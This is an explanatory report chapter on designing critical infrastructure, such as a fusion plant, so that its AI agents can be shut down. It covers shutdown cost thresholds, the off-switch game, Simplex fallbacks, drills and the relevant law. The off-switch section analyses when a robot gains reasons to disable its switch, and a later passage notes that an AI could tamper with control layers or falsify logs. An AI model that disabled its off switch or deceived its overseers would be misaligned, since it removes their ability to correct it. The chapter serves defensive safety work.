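The other failure began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike found that the update required 21 pieces of input but the software supplied only 20, an ordinary programming error that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines, fewer than one in 100 of those running Windows, had already failed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

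In the blackout, a region lost a service that almost everyone uses, while the CrowdStrike failure disrupted many services that relied on the same product. A planned AI shutdown could do less harm than either, because hospitals could prepare and operators could work region by region. But the disruption could also last longer, because engineers in both outages were trying to restore the failed system, whereas people who switched off a dangerous AI would have to run the service without it.

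Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that shutting down an AI built into power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation. A one-day power cut in Spain did not come close to that. Their concern is more plausible for an outage lasting weeks, when hospitals would run out of generator fuel and water companies would run out of chemicals.

### A threshold for stopping

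The break-even calculation for an emergency shutdown can be written as a general rule. Let C be the outage cost, L the loss people fear, e the chance that the shutdown would prevent that loss, and p the probability of disaster without a shutdown. Stopping prevents an expected loss of p × e × L, so it is worthwhile when:

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose an AI helps run a region's power stations, and replacing it would cause weeks of shortages costing €20 billion. That is 25 to 50 times the €400 million to €800 million estimates for Spain's blackout. The feared disaster would cost €10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output, and a shutdown has an even chance of preventing it:

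20 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent

A risk of one in 250 would justify the shutdown. But a private operator might bear the whole outage cost and only 1 per cent of the disaster, because it cannot lose more than it owns:

20 billion / (0.5 × 100 billion) = 0.4, or 40 per cent

If the risk of disaster is between 0.4 and 40 per cent, society would gain from a shutdown, but the operator would have a financial reason to refuse. If the outage cost more than €50 billion, the operator would lose money by shutting the system down even if disaster were certain.

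But an operator rarely bears the full cost of an outage. In Spain, households and shops bore much of the loss. If the operator paid only a tenth of the €20 billion, its threshold would fall to 4 per cent, still ten times society's. A law requiring it to compensate customers for every outage would raise the threshold again, although there are good reasons for such a law.

The danger can also grow without reaching the threshold. Suppose p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent over four years while dependence doubles the outage cost to €40 billion. Society's threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, so stopping is not worthwhile at the start or the end, even though the risk has doubled.

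### How uncertain is the danger?

Nobody can measure the probability p precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 per cent from 0.6 per cent. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but opinions about AI in general are little help in estimating p for one network of power stations.

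Disagreement among experts does not by itself justify leaving the system on. If half the experts put p at 0.01 per cent, half put it at 2 per cent, and officials trust them equally, the average is about 1 per cent. That is above the threshold of 0.4 per cent, but officials who waited for the experts to agree would still keep the system running.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, the legal idea that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay action against serious harm. The principle is less helpful for deciding whether to switch off a system that already runs a power grid, because a long blackout would also cause serious and partly irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the principle can forbid both action and inaction.

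A low threshold would also produce many shutdowns that look like mistakes. If officials stopped systems whenever p was 0.4 per cent, about 249 of every 250 shutdowns would stop a system that would not have caused a disaster. Each decision might be sound, but after three costly and apparently pointless shutdowns, a minister would probably find it hard to order another.

### The price of waiting

Officials may want to study the system before they stop it. Suppose p is 1 per cent, and a month of study would settle whether the danger is real. In that month the system would spread, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.4. Compared with never stopping, the expected benefits in billions of euros are:

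Stop now: 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 20 = 30

Study first: 0.01 × (1 − x) × (0.4 × 10,000 − 20) = 39.8 × (1 − x)

Here x is the chance that a real danger would cause the disaster before the month ended. If x is 10 per cent, studying first is worth about 36 billion. That is more than stopping immediately is worth, because officials would usually learn that they did not need to pay for an outage. If x is 30 per cent, studying first is worth about 28 billion, and officials should stop the system immediately. The two choices are worth the same when x is about 25 per cent.

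This calculation favours waiting because it assumes the study will give a definite answer. If officials still put p at about 1 per cent after a month, they would have gained nothing, and the shutdown would be less likely to work. A useful request for delay therefore specifies what evidence the study could find and how officials would respond to it.

### Who decides?

At the fusion plant, the operator, five suppliers, the grid company and a government regulator could each claim a say in whether to shut down, and they bear different shares of the losses. A neighbouring country that would suffer 5 per cent of the losses from an outage and 10 per cent of those from a disaster would want a shutdown once the risk of disaster reached 0.2 per cent, well before the operator would, but it may have no authority over the plant.

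Rules for combining these opinions have drawbacks. If five parties must all agree, and each would independently recognise a real emergency 80 per cent of the time, they would order a shutdown in only 33 per cent of emergencies. If any one of them can order it, they would miss almost no emergencies, but the plant would shut down needlessly more often. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm from each party in a year, it would face about a 10 per cent chance of a needless shutdown every year.

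Legislators have concentrated on making shutdown possible. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, though legislators have postponed the duties for such systems until at least December 2027. A Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, while taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Neither text set a level of risk at which someone had to shut a system down.

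Competition makes it harder for one company to shut down its system alone. Druzin and colleagues compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to continue although all would do better if everyone stopped. A power company that switched off its trading agent would lose business to rivals that kept theirs, so a regulator might have to shut down all the agents together.

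### Letting a system out

Owners may also give up control deliberately. Sotala gives five reasons why they might release an AI that they could have kept confined:

- It brings economic benefits, or rivals have already released theirs.
- The owners are criminals or terrorists who want to use it.
- They think that confining it is morally wrong.
- They are confident that it is safe, because they trust its values or doubt its abilities.
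- They are desperate, for example because they are close to death and hope that it can save them.

He presents these as possible routes and does not estimate how likely each is. Economic benefit and confidence seem the most relevant to infrastructure, since both grow with a good record. If the maintenance agent goes three years without a serious error, the plant's managers might let it approve its own postponements. That record is some evidence that the agent handles ordinary conditions well, but it provides little evidence about a fault that would appear once in 30 years.

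In a crisis, people might take risks out of desperation. For example, an operator trying to restore power after a blackout might remove the gateways between agents to save time, and perhaps nobody would put them back.

### The off-switch game

Potential losses from an outage can also change an AI's reasons for keeping its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can bypass the switch and take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide. She knows U, so if she is rational, she lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

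The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when she is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. This is because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. If she presses the switch, the action would have been bad for her, so stopping also serves the robot's goal.

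Suppose U is +10 with a probability of 80 per cent and −50 with a probability of 20 per cent. Acting without a switch is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. With the switch, the human blocks the bad action, so the value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Having the switch is therefore worth 10 more than running without one. (Δ itself is 8, because it compares the switch with the robot's best alternative, which is to turn itself off for a value of 0.)

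The published game treats being off as harmless. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, gives it a value of −C, where C is the outage cost. A rational human now presses the switch only if U is below −C, since otherwise the outage would be worse than the action:

| Outage cost C | Does she stop the bad action? | Value with a switch | Value without | What the switch is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
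| 0 | Yes | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| 30 | Yes | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 60 | No | −2 | −2 | 0 |

At a cost of 60, the switch still works, but she would never use it, so the robot loses nothing by disabling it. This is true even though the robot shares her interests and she makes no mistakes.

If she does make mistakes, the robot has a reason to disable the switch. Suppose she accidentally presses it in 5 per cent of the cases where she should leave the robot running. With no outage cost, the switch is still worth 9.6. With an outage cost of 60, every press is a mistake, and the switch is worth −2.9. Dependence has made the switch harmful from the robot's point of view, and perhaps from the plant manager's too.

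Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also examine human error, but do not include the cost of an outage. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A robot that is confident about what a human wants may do better by ignoring her if she is unreliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

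*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, however, that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it becomes inefficient. A supplier competing for the plant's business would therefore be tempted to sell a more confident agent because it would be more useful on most days, even though it would be harder to correct when something went badly wrong.

The game covers a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Current language-model agents are also not built to maximise a person's interests under carefully measured uncertainty. The game is more useful for identifying what could give an agent a reason to accept an off switch than for predicting what the plant's agents would do.

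### Reasons for less alarm

Societies do shut down dangerous systems, even when doing so is expensive. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, yet it ran no reactors between September 2013 and August 2015. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and US airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars.

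Warnings about an AI may be clear too. A network that skips inspections might damage one pump before it damages a whole plant, and operators could respond by cutting one link with little disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that depending on a system doesn't always prevent people from intervening, and that an ordinary off switch often works. Sometimes it will be right to leave the system on. If an AI prevents blackouts that would kill people, switching it off over a tiny risk could do more harm than good.

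In these precedents, the authorities acted late. Japan acted after reactors had melted, and most regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. After the first crash, the American regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff likewise let a test continue after an alert, although stopping it would have disrupted little.

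Japan and the airlines also had substitutes. Japanese utilities burned more imported gas, coal and oil, and airlines used other aircraft or cancelled flights. The shutdowns were expensive, but most homes kept their electricity and most passengers could still travel.

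## How could infrastructure be built so that its AI can be turned off?

The fusion plant's operators could run a simpler controller in the control room beside the plasma-control agent, ready to take over when the agent fails or someone switches it off. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It is a form of run-time assurance, which means checking that a system is safe while it operates as well as beforehand.

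### A simple controller on standby

In a Simplex system, a complex controller, which may be an AI, normally runs the machine. A safety controller, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller before it is too late to recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller optimises the flight, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

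Simplex suits AI because nobody has to prove that a neural network is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that puts most of the burden of proof on the safety controller and the decision module, so that regulators could approve a machine whose main controller is too complex to verify. Testing the AI beforehand is still worthwhile, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing cannot guarantee that the system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

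The decision module needs a way to identify which states the safety controller can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything yet, but the state is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time. Staff can safely switch the AI off whenever the state is recoverable.

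Engineers often approximate the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

x′Px ≤ 1

Here x is a column of numbers listing how far the machine is from its target in each respect, x′ is the same list written as a row, and P is a grid of numbers that sets how much each deviation counts. Engineers choose P so that the safety controller always keeps x′Px at or below 1. Suppose the limit is 50 millimetres for the plasma's displacement alone and 20 per cent for an error in its current alone. A plasma that is 30 millimetres off centre with a current error of 16 per cent gives (30/50)² + (16/20)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which puts it at the edge of the ellipsoid although neither deviation has reached its own limit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that any unverified controller may run the machine while its state is inside the ellipsoid.

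### How early the switch has to happen

Suppose only the plasma's vertical position matters. As in the earlier example, a displacement grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 10 milliseconds if nothing opposes it. A plasma x millimetres off centre therefore drifts away at x/10 millimetres per millisecond. If the safety controller can push back at up to 5 millimetres per millisecond, it can hold any displacement up to 50 millimetres, and the region is x²/50² ≤ 1.

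The decision module cannot wait until 50 millimetres, because measuring, deciding and switching take time. Let that delay be d milliseconds, and suppose that in the meantime the AI pushes the wrong way as hard as the coils allow. The displacement then grows at x/10 + 5, so x + 50 is multiplied by exp(d/10), and it must not exceed 100. The latest safe switching point is therefore:

s = 50 × (2 × exp(−d/10) − 1)

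If the AI merely goes silent and the coils stop correcting the plasma, the switch can come later, at 50 × exp(−d/10). Rounded down, the switching points are:

| Delay | AI goes silent | AI pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 45 mm | 40 mm |
| 5 ms | 30 mm | 10 mm |
| 7 ms | 24 mm | None |

If the safety controller took more than about 6.9 milliseconds to take over, a hostile or badly broken AI could push even a perfectly centred plasma too far for the controller to recover. Engineers would then need to make the switch faster or limit how hard the AI can drive the coils.

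A common shortcut is to shrink the region by the fastest possible change multiplied by the time step. Here the fastest change is 10 millimetres per millisecond, so a delay of 1 millisecond gives a switching point of 40 millimetres, almost the same as the exact answer. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the shortcut gives no switching point, although a safe one exists.

The decision module can also calculate ahead, letting the AI's next command through only if the safety controller could still recover afterwards. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions versions that check whole sequences of commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the calculation runs out of time. All these methods depend on how accurately engineers know the recoverable region. The plant switches to the weaker safety controller needlessly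 and loses output if they draw the region too small, and switches too late if they draw it too large.

The module normally returns control to the AI once the machine has recovered, but a lock has to prevent this when people have switched the AI off on purpose.

### Where Simplex fails

Simplex requires a working safety controller. The plant's engineers eventually moved the plasma into conditions that only the agent could handle, so the plant's normal operation was no longer within the conventional program's recoverable region. They could return to that region and accept 90 per cent of full output, or give the safety controller the smaller job of ending the pulse. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes simple halt procedures as a typical job for a safety controller. But a tokamak needs about a minute of steering to stop gently, so the engineers would have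 to verify a controller for that minute. Otherwise, their only fallback would be to fire the frozen pellets and accept a disruption.

False sensor readings can defeat the method even with a good safety controller. In the usual design, described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. If a faulty or compromised sensor reported every displacement as 15 millimetres smaller than it was, a module set to switch at 40 millimetres would not switch until the true displacement reached 55, and the safety controller would then steer by the same false readings. Adding a second identical sensor protects against a broken part, but both sensors would have any design error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because components that learn often have faults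 common to all copies. The plant could check its magnetic sensors against a camera.

The safety controller also depends on the system it runs on. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. If all three parts share an operating system and it crashes, nothing is left to take over. Separate hardware solves this problem but adds cost.

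### Fallbacks for the other agents

The same idea works for agents that do not steer anything, if someone can name a simple replacement and a condition for switching to it.

| Agent | Simple replacement | When to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | Conventional controller | The plasma nears the edge of the recoverable region |
| Maintenance | Fixed inspection calendar | More than 17 inspections are overdue |
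| Trading | Standing offer for the plant's scheduled output | Sales exceed what the plant can reliably deliver |
| Forecasting | Grid operator's forecast | Errors stay above a set limit for a week |
| Security | Fixed list of permitted connections | The agent reverses an engineer's command |

The threshold of 17 overdue inspections comes from the same reasoning as the plasma example. Suppose three inspections fall due each week and the repair crews can do five, so the backlog shrinks by two a week under the fixed calendar. If the equipment can tolerate a backlog for ten weeks, the plant can recover from up to 20 overdue inspections. Staff check once a week, and the agent could postpone all three new inspections between checks, so staff have to switch to the fixed calendar when the number exceeds 17. Switching would end the inspection loop even if nobody had worked out what caused it.

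The replacements also have to work together. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts for this, in which each component guarantees something that the others assume. The trading side might guarantee that the plant's power target never changes by more than 5 megawatts a minute, and engineers would verify the plasma's safety controller on that assumption. If the trading agent broke the contract, the standing offer would replace it while the other agents kept running. But a contract covers only interactions that someone thought of, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to write one about the inspections before they began to slip.

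The guarantees are also weaker outside physical systems, because engineers can calculate how fast a plasma moves but have no equation for everything a language model might recommend. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from such models, borrows the idea of treating the AI as untrusted. The model proposes an action, and a separate evaluator runs a series of checks and reports the first one the action fails. The framework does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system. The plant could run similar checks on the maintenance agent's proposals, but passing them would not prove that a proposal is safe.

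### Failing safe or failing operational

A system fails safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state, usually off. It fails operational if it keeps providing its service despite the fault. The two aims conflict whenever people depend on the service.

Chemical plants are usually designed to fail safe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a common design in which a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken wire has the same effect as an alarm. Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken circuit breaker should disconnect the system follows the same logic.

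But under this rule, each breaker adds another way to lose the service. Suppose the plant and its partners have 50 links, and the breaker on each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one needless disconnection is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent a year. Losing one link might do little harm. But if ten plants used the same model of breaker on their plasma controllers and a faulty update broke all ten, the rule would take 4 gigawatts off the grid at once, which could cause a blackout even though all the AI systems were working properly.

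Failing safe can also reveal tampering. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Perez recounts that the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. The plant lost production, but if the system had ignored the fault and kept running, the plant might have gone without working protection for months.

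Using several detectors can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each detector wrongly calls for a stop in 2 per cent of runs and misses 1 per cent of real emergencies, independently of the others:

| Rule | Needless stops in 10,000 runs | Misses in 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One detector decides | 200 | 100 |
| Any one of three can stop the plant | 588 | Fewer than 1 |
| Two of three must agree | 12 | 3 |

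Requiring two out of three detectors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than relying on one. Most of the benefit disappears if all three run the same software, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

Engineers can also reduce the conflict by disconnecting the AI without disconnecting the machine. A breaker between an AI and the tritium ventilation, for example, can cut off the AI's commands and leave the fans running at a fixed setting. Simplex does this for steering, so the AI fails safe while the plant keeps running. Where no replacement controller exists, engineers have to choose which failure they prefer, and the choice can differ between links. The link between trading and maintenance can be cut for days without harm, but cutting the link to the plasma's coils does harm within a tenth of a second.

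### Controls the AI cannot reach

Perez argues that stopping an agent must depend on controls that it cannot alter, disable or get around. Such controls are possible because a language model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Staff can block that program by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods to AI, warns that an AI with general abilities could in principle act on any of the layers meant to control it, and that false logs would deprive its overseers of the information they need.

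For the plant, this means a protection system with its own hardware and sensors. The system can send data to the AI over a link that is physically able to carry signals in only one direction. Reprogramming the protection system should require someone to turn a key on its cabinet. The Saudi plant's safety controllers had such a key, but staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming.

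People near a machine also need a way to stop it. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. He proposes that the law require makers of AI-controlled equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to trigger a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge.

Installing a stop button is not enough, because people may not press it even when it works and is easy to see. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove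 that the campaign worked.

Stop buttons that are easy to reach are also easy to misuse. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider had died. At the fusion plant, a needless stop could damage the machine, so a button in the control room should start a controlled ramp-down if steering still works and fire the pellets only if steering has failed.

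Anyone standing at the machine should be able to stop it, but a stop command sent over a network should carry proof of who sent it. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Machinery standards already distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut. The plant's agents could be stopped in similar stages. The night-shift engineer would first block new trades and postponements, then switch to the simple replacements, and then cancel pending tasks and revoke the agents' credentials. She would cut power last, after copying the logs, since a sudden cut can corrupt them. Built-in delays would also help. If large trades took effect only after ten minutes, and the system kept deleted files for a week, a stop that came slightly late could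 still prevent the harm.

### When the supplier stops first

Infrastructure operators sometimes lose access to an AI without their consent. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days before the order, so few essential services can have depended on it. A similar order for an older model might have stopped many essential services.

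*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on British finance, treats this kind of dependence as a risk in itself. An AI can be accurate, fair and well supervised, and still leave a company unable to cope if the AI's provider fails. Shelby sorts AI components by how easily a service could do without them. A component is substitutable if the company could switch to another model in acceptable time, degradable if it could fall back on a slower or manual process, and irreducible if the service would stop without it.

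He also recommends counting agents by model provider. The plant has five suppliers, but if four of their products run on the same underlying model, losing that model would stop four agents at once. The plant's contracts could require the plasma-control and security agents to use different models. Software that hides the differences between models makes them easier to swap, though staff would still have to test how the replacement behaves.

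### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby mainly argues that a fallback is fictional unless its staff are still competent to run it and practise often enough. In his example, a bank's AI assistant answers customers while a call centre stands ready to take over. Managers might see that the call centre is underused and shrink it until it can no longer handle the calls, while the risk register still lists it as a fallback.

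In Shelby's terms, the fusion plant's plasma-control agent went from degradable to irreducible once the monthly practice stopped, although the agent itself had not changed.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when automation does the work. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The drop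 appeared within months, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

The pilots' results suggest that the plant's drills should concentrate on diagnosis, because an operator may remember how to adjust a coil but no longer notice that a sensor is wrong.

Equipment also decays. Suppose a standby controller develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, and only a test reveals it. If staff test it every month and repair what they find, it will be broken about 0.4 per cent of the time. Yearly tests raise that to about 5 per cent, and tests every ten years to about 37 per cent. Both of Portugal's stations for restarting the grid failed at their first attempt when they were needed in the 2025 blackout.

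Practice does not guarantee that people will act. Pilots are trained and required to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases. A good drill therefore has engineers practise deciding to shut down as well as the procedure, for instance by giving them an ambiguous alarm when a shutdown would lose revenue. Drills can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which operators had disabled several protection systems.

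Running the plant on the conventional program during a drill lowers output by 40 megawatts, which costs $2,400 an hour in lost sales. Twelve eight-hour drills a year would cost about $230,000, less than the plant would lose in half a day of full shutdown.

The whole fallback costs much more. Suppose the second controller, its hardware, its operators and the drills cost $3 million a year. Without this fallback, losing the agent would stop the plant for 60 days at $576,000 a day, or $34.6 million. The fallback would cut that loss to $3.5 million, saving $31.1 million each time, so it pays for itself only if the chance of losing the agent is above about 10 per cent a year. Many operators would estimate a lower chance and reasonably decide not to pay for it.

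That calculation leaves out the hospital and the 20,000 homes that the plant heats. It also leaves out the benefit Gruetzemacher emphasises, that officials are more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. By the rule in the previous section, a fallback that cuts the outage cost by nine-tenths cuts the level of risk that justifies a shutdown by the same proportion. Most of these benefits go to people other than the operator, which is a reason for the law to require fallbacks.

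### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button that halts them in a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. AI used as a safety component in electricity supply belongs to the first group, so the plasma-control agent would probably need its stop function by December 2027. The trading agent would probably not count as high-risk, and Article 14 has no provision for networks of several companies' agents.

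Perez finds other gaps in the Act. It does not define a safe state or specify who may order a restart. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, but the company has to make that judgement itself, largely on information from the supplier. Public authorities can take a product off the market, but none has the power to use the stop function.

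Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those cover an AI system in operation: the EU's Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

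American rules are weaker. In December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners also recommended human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and warned that operators may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. Operators do not have to follow this guidance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, is binding and requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy based on a recognised framework. Such a policy might include a tested fallback, but an operator could also comply with a written plan that nobody practises.

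California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as covering the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. It would have required developers to state the conditions for a full shutdown in advance and to consider the risk that one would disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to build a fallback that would reduce that risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 and not passed, comes closer to requiring a fallback. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down its technology after a defined incident. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring that operations be able to move to a backup system or an earlier version.

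Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, mostly legal authority was lacking for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means for vehicles, robots and agents. These figures are rough, because two language models classified the incidents and the public database they came from cannot be complete. The difference still matters for infrastructure, because a new legal power to stop a power station's AI would achieve little if nobody had built a way to turn it off.

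Perez therefore proposes requiring every company that controls part of an agentic system to maintain a way to stop that part. Before deployment, these companies would agree on a joint plan for interrupting the whole system. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to halt a specified activity. The agency would have to give its reasons and set the conditions for restarting, and each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. These limits are meant to keep officials from using the power too freely, but mistakenly halting a system that supplies electricity could cause harm within hours.

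He also proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum level of service when their AI is off. Regulators would set the level for each sector, such as enough to triage patients or maintain water supplies. Meeting that minimum would cost much less than duplicating everything. The fusion plant's minimum might be heat for the hospital and the 20,000 homes, which gas boilers could provide if someone tested them every month.
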